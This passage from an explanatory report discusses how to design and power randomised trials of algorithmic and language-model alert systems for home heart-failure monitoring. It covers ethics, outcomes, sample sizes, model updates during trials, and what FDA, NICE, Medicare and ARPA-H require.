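They also looked for a jump at a score of 65 among patients whose scores nobody had seen, and found no clear one. This makes it less likely that something other than the alert caused the drop. But the confidence interval for the drop contained zero when they included patients more than nine points from the cutoff. The estimated change in deaths was −0.4 percentage points, with an interval from −6.4 to 5.6, so the study provides very little evidence about survival. The CONCERN results also suggest that fewer transfers may not be a benefit.

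The method also estimates the effect only near the cutoff, and a patient who scores 85 might benefit more or not at all. It fails if staff can change a score enough to move it across the cutoff. Gallo and colleagues used each patient's highest score. Treatment after an alert could have changed that score, although they found no sign that it had.

Programmes that adjust their cutoffs need to compare patients from the same period. *Effectiveness of an Emergency Department–Based Machine Learning Clinical Decision Support Tool*, a protocol for a study of fall prevention, does this by grouping patients by arrival date. An agent like Sentinel gives one of four levels instead of a score, so researchers can't compare patients just above and just below a cutoff. They could still randomise the response to a level, for example by having staff review a randomly chosen half of the "monitor" readings the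 same day instead of within 14 days.

### Is it right to withhold alerts?

In a withheld-alert control group, a computer may hold data suggesting that a patient is getting worse, but nobody tells the patient or the doctor. This seems worse than usual care, in which the data do not exist.

The usual justification for giving a control group no alerts or monitoring is equipoise, meaning uncertainty among informed clinicians about which arm is better for patients. Clinicians have good reason to be uncertain about many home alerts. Some groups did worse with alerts or monitoring in DOT-HF, ACCOMPLISH and ALLEVIATE-HF, though chance could explain some of those differences. Control patients in such trials may have lost nothing, and may even have been better off.

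Even when it is uncertain whether alerts help in general, no clinician doubts the need to phone a patient whose oxygen saturation is 80%. A trial should therefore have a safety override, a short list of extreme readings that staff see and act on in every arm. This slightly weakens the comparison, because the trial can't test alerts for those readings, but those alerts don't need testing. The list has to stay short because adding a reading such as a 2 kg weight gain would turn the control arm into a threshold-rule arm.

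The consent form should also tell patients plainly that nobody may be watching their readings, and staff should repeat this when they hand over the equipment. Otherwise, someone who wears a sensor may assume that a nurse will phone if anything is wrong, and may put off calling about breathlessness. That delay would harm the control patients and make the alerts look more useful than they are.

Equipoise can also be lost once telemonitoring becomes standard care. Withholding alerts from German patients who are entitled to it would be hard to justify, so researchers in Germany should compare AI triage with the existing service.

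### A protocol for a language-model agent

This hypothetical trial asks both whether alerts help and whether an agent like Sentinel sends better ones than threshold rules. The numbers are illustrative.

| Element | Choice |
|---|---|
| Patients | Adults who left hospital after heart failure in the past 30 days, where monitoring is not standard care |
| Equipment | Scale, blood pressure cuff and finger sensor, used daily for six months in every arm |
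| Agent arm | Staff receive the agent's alerts |
| Rules arm | Staff receive alerts from threshold rules |
| Withheld-alert arm | Staff receive only safety overrides |
| Unit of randomisation | Individual patients, in equal numbers within each clinic |
| Responders | One team of heart failure nurses, with a physician on call day and night |
| Emergency alert | Call within an hour |
| Urgent alert | Call the same day |
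| Safety override, all arms | Oxygen saturation below 85%, or systolic pressure below 80 or above 200 |

The agent and the rules both process every patient's readings, but the server shows staff only the alerts for that patient's trial arm. The researchers can therefore identify when the two systems would have disagreed. If both systems flag the same patient on the same day, the choice between them should make no difference, so any advantage has to come from cases where they disagree.

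During three months of silent running, the researchers adjust the rules to produce as many emergency and urgent alerts as the agent does. Otherwise the agent could do better in the trial simply because more of its alerts get a call within an hour.

Because one team serves all three arms, every alert has the same format. It gives the level of urgency, the reading and the past month's values, but not the agent's reasoning, so nurses cannot easily tell which system sent it or learn from the agent's explanations. However, the trial then tests only the agent's sorting. If the researchers think the explanations are a large part of the agent's value, they should show them to staff and randomise clinics instead.

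The nurse responds to every alert in the same way, first asking a fixed set of questions about symptoms and missed tablets. The nurse then increases the diuretic dose by protocol, arranges a visit, sends the patient to hospital or records why no action is needed. A second call follows within 48 hours. If a patient in either arm sends no readings for two days, a nurse phones. The researchers record the measures proposed in the editorial on ALLEVIATE-HF. According to the American College of Cardiology, these include the time to acknowledge an alert, the number of overrides and whether staff completed each step.

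The published protocol should follow SPIRIT-AI, a checklist that Cruz Rivera, Liu and colleagues (2020) set out in *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence*. It adds 15 items to the standard list for trial protocols. Researchers must state the version of the software, how it obtains its data, what happens when data are missing or poor, what it outputs and how staff use the output. They must also plan how to analyse its errors or explain why they will not. For this agent, that means naming the model, its instructions and its tools, and stating what it does when a search of the patient's records fails. A companion checklist, CONSORT-AI, covers the report of the finished trial. A badly designed trial can satisfy both checklists, because they cover what researchers disclose but don't specify a control arm.

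An independent committee reviews the results every six months and can stop an arm. ACCOMPLISH had similar rules for its quarterly analyses. It could stop for success if the probability that a version of monitoring was better than usual care exceeded 99.1%, and for futility if that probability fell below 40%. The success threshold is high because frequent checks make it more likely that a good result will appear by chance. But 40% seems too easy to fall below early on, when a few unlucky admissions could make a useful programme look futile.

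In this trial, the committee would consider stopping for futility only after half the patients had finished. It could stop for success only with at least a 99% probability of benefit, but could stop for harm with a 90% probability that an arm increases deaths.

Some problems need a response sooner than six months. If a patient dies or enters intensive care within 48 hours of a reading that the agent assigned to its lowest level, a physician outside the trial team examines the case within a week. If the agent has made an error that could recur, such as reading pounds as kilograms, the committee pauses the agent arm and its patients switch to the threshold rules. They also switch if the agent is out of service for more than 12 hours.

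## Outcomes, sample sizes and changing models

The hypothetical trial of a language-model agent still needs a primary outcome and a sample size. These depend on each other, because a trial must be very large to measure an effect on a rare outcome.

### Choosing an outcome

Death from any cause is the most reliable outcome, since researchers seldom miss a death or argue about whether it happened. Its main weakness is that deaths are rare. A six-month trial of 400 patients might record 12 deaths in the control arm and eight in the alert arm. That is a one-third reduction, but with so few deaths the trial could neither show that the alerts save lives nor rule it out. Counting only cardiovascular deaths removes some unrelated ones, but someone then has to judge the cause of each death. It would also miss the death of a patient who became dehydrated on extra diuretics, fell and suffered a fatal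 head injury.

Heart failure admission is more common and closer to what the alerts are meant to prevent, but alerts can also cause admissions. Suppose they keep 20 people out of hospital and lead doctors to admit 20 others for one night as a precaution. Both arms then have the same number of admissions, although 20 patients avoided a serious illness. Deaths also distort the count, because a patient who dies in the first month can't be admitted in the second. A programme that harmed its frailest patients could therefore seem to reduce admissions. In ACCOMPLISH, Yende and colleagues ran an additional analysis of readmissions that allowed for deaths.

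Doctors also have to decide which admissions are for heart failure. A breathless patient may have both fluid in the lungs and a chest infection, and a doctor who has just seen a heart failure alert may be more likely to record heart failure. All-cause readmission doesn't depend on this judgement, and it counts admissions for harm such as kidney damage from too much diuretic. But it also counts many admissions that no alert could prevent. Suppose alerts cut heart failure admissions from 20% of patients to 15%, and another 30% are admitted only for other reasons. All-cause admissions then fall from 50% to 45%, and a trial needs about 1,560 patients per arm to detect the difference, compared with 900 if it counts only heart failure admissions.

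Days alive at home combines deaths and admissions, and a cautious night in hospital lowers a patient's score by only one day. The effect of that night on the result depends on the analysis. In ACCOMPLISH, about 60% of patients spent all 90 days at home, and the analysis used only the ranking of patients' scores. A patient with 89 days ranked below all of them, so one night could count heavily. Comparing average days gives that night much less weight, but a few very long stays can then dominate the result. ACCOMPLISH also scored every death as −1, which treats a death on day 5 the same as one on day 85. The measure also counts a day at home in full even if the patient is too breathless to get out of bed and a relative does the nursing.

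Health status, usually measured by questionnaire, covers what the other outcomes leave out. But patients who know that a nurse is watching their readings may rate their health more highly, and patients who have died can't answer, so the arm with more survivors can have a lower average score. Suppose each arm has 100 patients, of whom 90 would score 70 and the ten sickest would score 40. If those ten die in the control arm but alerts save all ten in the other, the control arm averages 70 and the alert arm 67. A win ratio avoids this by comparing pairs of patients on death first, but the questionnaire may then decide most pairs, as it probably did in ALLEVIATE-HF.

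The average number of days alive at home over six months is probably the best primary outcome for a trial of home alerts. It counts prevented deaths, prevented admissions and unnecessary admissions on one scale. Researchers should also report deaths and the number, length and cause of admissions separately, so that readers can see which changed.

### Explaining a neutral result

A trial that finds no difference is much more useful if its records show where the response failed. The editorial on ALLEVIATE-HF, quoted by the American College of Cardiology, proposed several measures that would show this. The table includes some of them and adds staff hours and missed deteriorations.

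| Measure | What a poor figure would suggest |
|---|---|
| Time from alert to acknowledgement | Alerts wait unread, perhaps overnight or at weekends |
| Share of alerts acted on within 48 to 72 hours | Staff see the alerts, but patients are not treated in time |
| Reasons for not acting | Alerts repeat what staff already know, or other illnesses set them off |
| Staff hours per 100 patients | The programme has too few staff or too many alerts |
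| Deteriorations without an alert | The software misses patients, or patients send no readings |

Researchers need to define these measures before the trial starts, because "acted on" could mean a phone call or a change of treatment. In ACCOMPLISH, staff responded to nearly every alert, but the programme may have changed patients' care very little. Among patients insured by UPMC, 41.8% to 46.7% of those in the four monitoring groups saw a primary care doctor within a week of discharge, about the same as in usual care.

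Researchers can count missed deteriorations by checking whether an alert came in the week before each admission. Suppose 15 of 60 admissions had no alert, and in ten of those 15 the patient had sent no readings for several days. A more accurate model could have helped with at most the other five.

### How many patients a trial needs

Power is the chance that a trial will find a statistically significant difference if the effect is real. For an outcome that each patient either has or doesn't have, the number of patients needed in each arm for 80% power at the 5% level is approximately:

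n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of patients with the outcome in each arm. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power, and the square of their sum is about 7.85. For a fall in admissions from 20% to 15%, the square brackets contain 0.16 + 0.1275 = 0.2875, and the squared difference is 0.0025. The trial therefore needs 7.85 × 0.2875 ÷ 0.0025, or about 900 patients per arm.

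Because the formula squares the difference, halving the effect roughly quadruples the required size of the trial. In the earlier example, accurate alerts prevented 12 of 200 admissions among 1,000 patients, lowering the admission rate from 20% to 18.8%. A trial would need about 17,000 patients per arm to detect that difference.

| Outcome | Control arm | Alert arm | Patients per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
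| Admission | 20% | 15% | 900 |
| Admission | 20% | 18.8% | 17,000 |
| Admission, higher-risk patients | 40% | 37.6% | 6,500 |
| Death, at the rates in TIM-HF2 | 11.3% | 7.9% | 1,200 |
| Death, with a 6% relative reduction | 11.3% | 10.6% | 31,000 |

TIM-HF2 had about 770 patients per arm. Even if the true effect on deaths was as large as the trial's estimate, a trial of that size had only about a 60% chance of detecting it.

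Showing that AI triage beats threshold rules is even harder. In the invented figures used to compare control arms, 18.0% of patients were admitted to hospital with rules and 17.8% with AI. A trial would need about 577,000 patients per arm to detect that difference, and nobody will run one that large. A company whose software offers such a small gain would do better to show that it saves staff time and flags the same patients as the rules at least as early.

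Patients who never use the equipment also increase the sample size a trial needs. In ACCOMPLISH, only about 60% of those assigned to monitoring enrolled in it. If alerts lowered admissions by five percentage points among users, but 40% of the monitoring arm never took part, the difference between the arms would shrink to three points. A trial would then need about 2,600 patients per arm instead of 900.

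### Reaching those numbers

A trial can enrol far fewer patients if it analyses only those who trigger an alert, as in ALLEVIATE-HF. In the earlier example, the software flagged 280 of 1,000 patients, including 160 of the 200 who would have been admitted to hospital without alerts. Alerts reduced admissions in the flagged group from 160 to 148, or from 57.1% to 52.9%. To detect this reduction, a trial would need about 2,100 flagged patients per arm, so it would have to enrol about 7,500 per arm, compared with 17,000 if it analysed everyone. The number is smaller because patients who never trigger an alert add chance variation but no information about the effect of alerts. This method works only if the software also runs in the control group, with its alerts withheld, and follow-up starts at each patient's first alert.

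Recruitment is often the main obstacle. ACCOMPLISH screened 10,066 patients to enrol 1,286 over about three and a half years. At that pace, enrolling 34,000 would take about 90 years. A trial conducted through health records could go much faster if health systems randomised people who already use remote monitoring and changed only the software that sorts their readings. An ethics board would have to decide what consent this requires.

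Records also make it easier to follow patients. Yende and colleagues used medical records and insurance claims, and lost 2.5% of patients to follow-up instead of the 10% they had expected. Partly for that reason, they could reduce the planned sample from 1,500 to 1,281 patients with little loss of power. Records from a single hospital group would miss admissions to hospitals outside it.

Enrolling higher-risk patients allows a smaller trial if the alerts reduce their risk by the same proportion as in lower-risk patients. In the table, a trial needs 6,500 patients per arm to detect a 6% relative reduction when 40% of the control arm enters hospital, compared with 17,000 when 20% does. But the Kaiser Permanente analysis described earlier estimated that a follow-up programme did less for the sickest patients. If the relative reduction fell from 6% to 3% in the higher-risk group, the trial would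 need about 26,000 patients per arm, more than the 17,000 needed in the lower-risk group.

An adaptive design can reduce a trial's sample size if one option is clearly better or worse than the others, but it makes little difference when they all perform alike. ACCOMPLISH had ten interim analyses and still enrolled its full revised sample.

Pooling trials is the most realistic way to study small effects, but the trials need the same outcomes and similar control arms. DANLOGIC-HF, HERO and REMOTI-HF, the planned trials of implant algorithms described earlier, would together have 2,276 patients, far short of 34,000. Their control arms also differ, so a pooled result would combine answers to different questions. Teams can avoid this mismatch by agreeing on definitions and comparisons before their trials start.

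### When the model changes during a trial

A company may replace its language model several times during a long trial. Critics of outcome trials can reasonably object that the results will describe software nobody uses any more. Researchers have three ways to deal with this:

| Approach | What a positive result would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the model | This version and its response pathway help patients | Whether later versions do as well |
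| Allow updates under a pre-set rule | Software maintained under this rule helps patients on average | Which versions helped |
| Test the response pathway with interchangeable models | The pathway helps when any model of a set standard triggers it | Whether one model is better than another |

Freezing the model during a trial gives the clearest answer about one product. To do this, the researchers need either a guarantee that the supplier will keep that version running or their own copy of the model's files. After the trial, they can run the old and new versions on the same readings and use the conditions set out earlier to judge whether the result should carry over to the new version.

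Under a pre-set rule, the developer might submit a new version every six months. The researchers would run it on the past three months of stored readings. They would accept the new version if it flagged at least 95% of the patients the current version flagged, at least as early, and raised at most 10% more alerts. All patients in the arm would switch on the same day, and the server would record which version produced each alert. Whoever approves the update must not know the interim results in each arm, or they could replace a version because of poor results that arose by chance.

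A trial's average result can hide large differences between versions of a model. If the original version had no effect and its replacement reduced admissions by four percentage points, a trial that spent half its time on each would show a reduction of about two points. Comparing each version with control patients from the same months would help to separate their effects, but each comparison would include only half the patients.

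Trials that allow interchangeable models suit questions that will outlast any product. One example is whether a same-day call from a nurse who can prescribe is better than a next-day call. Researchers would randomise the response and let clinics use any triage software that met a set standard. A heart failure nurse's options change much more slowly than language models do, so the answer should stay useful for longer. The Duke Clinical Research Institute is leading a project with a related aim. The institute describes a consortium of health systems that will build the means to evaluate several AI tools for heart failure instead of a single product.

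Researchers can also shorten the trial. If 60 clinics each enrolled three patients a month, they would have 1,800 patients after ten months. That sample would be large enough to detect a fall in admissions from 20% to 15%. With six months of follow-up, the trial would take 16 months, and researchers might well be able to use one frozen version of the model throughout.

### What regulators and payers ask for

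The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as a device. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding FDA guidance issued in January, explains which software is exempt. Among other requirements, exempt software must let clinicians review the basis for its recommendations rather than rely mainly on them. FDA does not think clinicians can do this when a decision is urgent.

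Under the guidance, software is a device if it uses daily heart rate, oxygen saturation or blood pressure to predict a heart failure admission, or if it checks hourly oxygen and heart rate readings for deterioration. Whether FDA enforces device requirements can depend on the time frame. It does not intend to enforce them for a tool that estimates future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it does if the same tool predicts an event in the next 24 hours. An agent like Sentinel, which asks staff to contact some patients within an hour, would probably count as a device.

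The guidance only defines which software FDA regulates. It sets no evidence requirements for regulated devices, such as proof that a device reduces deaths or admissions. FDA withdrew separate guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software on 7 January, according to JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu*.

NICE, which advises the National Health Service in England, has considered outcomes directly. Its *Recommendations* of October 2024 accept HeartLogic and TriageHF as options for people with heart failure, provided specialists review the alerts and act on them. NICE says a third algorithm, HeartInsight, needs more research before routine use.

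The evidence behind this decision was weak. NICE's *Committee discussion* describes two key comparative studies of HeartLogic, with 68 and 161 people, and one of TriageHF, with 758. NICE's assessors rated the risk of bias as serious in the HeartLogic studies and critical in the TriageHF study. The economic model still used their estimates of 72% fewer hospital admissions with HeartLogic and 58% fewer with TriageHF. The TriageHF study found a 31% reduction when it used only data from before the pandemic. The model assumed no effect on deaths, because there was little evidence either way.

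The committee reasoned that even a small reduction in admissions would make the algorithms worth their cost. That is sensible if the reduction is real, but small studies with a high risk of bias can't establish that, and in DOT-HF, alerts from an implant were followed by more admissions. NICE asked the companies to help collect registry data on admissions, deaths, emergency visits and patients' own reports, but did not make approval depend on a randomised trial. NICE will review the guidance if new evidence is likely to change it.

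Medicare pays for remote monitoring without requiring evidence that a programme improves outcomes, and recent changes to its rules do not add such a requirement. Since January 2026, doctors have been able to bill for as few as two days of readings in a 30-day period, according to Medical Economics (2025). *CMS postpones RPM payment halt for 2 years* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Medicare's administrators postponed until 2029 a plan to stop paying for monitoring by outside companies. Yende and colleagues, whose programme closely followed Medicare's guidance, think the agency should reassess the role of monitoring after serious infections.

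Medicare has also adopted a compulsory payment scheme for specialists who treat heart failure or low back pain. It rewards them for detecting early signs that a condition is getting worse, according to ADvancing States' *2026 Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule*. Detection alone doesn't help a patient, so the scheme could encourage clinics to buy alert software with no proven benefit. Some private insurers have become more restrictive. Wicklund (2025) reported in *CMS Moves the Needle Forward on RPM Reimbursement* that UnitedHealthcare was cutting its coverage of remote monitoring to two uses.

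#### ADVOCATE

The strongest demand for outcome evidence comes from ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds ambitious health research. It wants an AI agent that can manage heart failure between visits and change prescriptions. ARPA-H's *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026) sets out a 39-month programme. In the first two years, agents have to match cardiologists on simulated cases. The share of appropriate triage decisions must exceed 85% in the first year and 95% in the second, and the rate of serious errors must fall below 3%. An agent that made 1,000 triage decisions a day could get nearly 50 of them wrong and still meet the second-year target.

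In the program's last 15 months, health systems will randomly assign patients to the agent or to usual care and track hospital admissions, emergency visits, cardiovascular deaths and serious adverse events. Because the control group gets usual care, these studies will test the whole service. ARPA-H expects developers to be able to update the agents during the studies in response to feedback, so it is important to set a rule for updates in advance.

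ARPA-H has chosen three companies to build agents, Stanford University to build software that supervises them, and teams led by Duke University and Kaiser Permanente to test them. The companies must apply for FDA authorisation within 24 months of their contracts, before the randomised studies begin. Haider Warraich, who manages the programme, said in Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents* that FDA could authorise a technology that improves outcomes for patients with heart failure. But the applications will probably have to rely mainly on comparisons with cardiologists, because the evidence on admissions and deaths will come later. If the contracts began around September 2026, the randomised studies would finish around the end of 2029.

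| | Main requirement | Is outcome evidence required? |
|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance | Software that predicts heart failure admissions is a device | Not by this guidance |
| NICE | Evidence of accuracy, effectiveness and cost | Considered, but small non-randomised studies were enough |
| Medicare payment | Enough days of readings | No |
| ADVOCATE | Accuracy targets, then randomised studies | Yes, but after the application to FDA |

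### Trials that could report by 2028

Several registered trials of algorithms in heart failure have completion dates before the end of 2028. The last column shows how far admissions would have to fall for each trial to have 80% power, if 20% of control patients were admitted.

| Trial | Patients | Comparison | Planned completion | Detectable fall from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DigiCare-HFrEF | 252 | Algorithm's advice on treatment or usual care | July 2026 | To about 8% |
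| DANLOGIC-HF | 1,428 | Care guided by HeartLogic or usual care | December 2027 | To about 14% |
| Chinese trial of AI medication advice | 1,200 | AI recommendations or standard care | December 2027 | To about 14% |
| HeartLogic threshold trial | 135 | Alert at an index of 10 or 16 | March 2028 | To about 5% |

DigiCare-HFrEF was due to finish first, but it won't show whether algorithms keep patients out of hospital, because its primary outcome is a medication score after three months, according to the registry record reproduced in Syfrah (2026). In the trial, an algorithm sorts patients by risk and suggests treatment, and clinicians confirm each suggestion before it reaches the patient.

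The Chinese trial has a more important primary outcome, readmission for heart failure or cardiovascular death within a year. According to Syfrah (2026), it will randomise 60 hospitals instead of individual patients, so the effect will have to be somewhat larger than the table suggests for the trial to detect it. The software uses data that patients upload to recommend medication, so the trial is more like AIM-POWER than a test of alerts.

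The HeartLogic threshold trial comes close to randomising patients only to different cutoffs, but its arms will also differ in treatment, according to the record reproduced in Syfrah (2026). An index of 10 will trigger a set plan for increasing medication in one arm, while doctors in the other arm, which uses the usual cutoff of 16, will respond as they prefer. If the first arm does better, the earlier alert, the treatment plan or both could be responsible.

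DANLOGIC-HF is the largest of the four and the most likely to show whether acting on an implant's alerts helps patients. None of the four compares AI triage with threshold rules using the same readings and staff.
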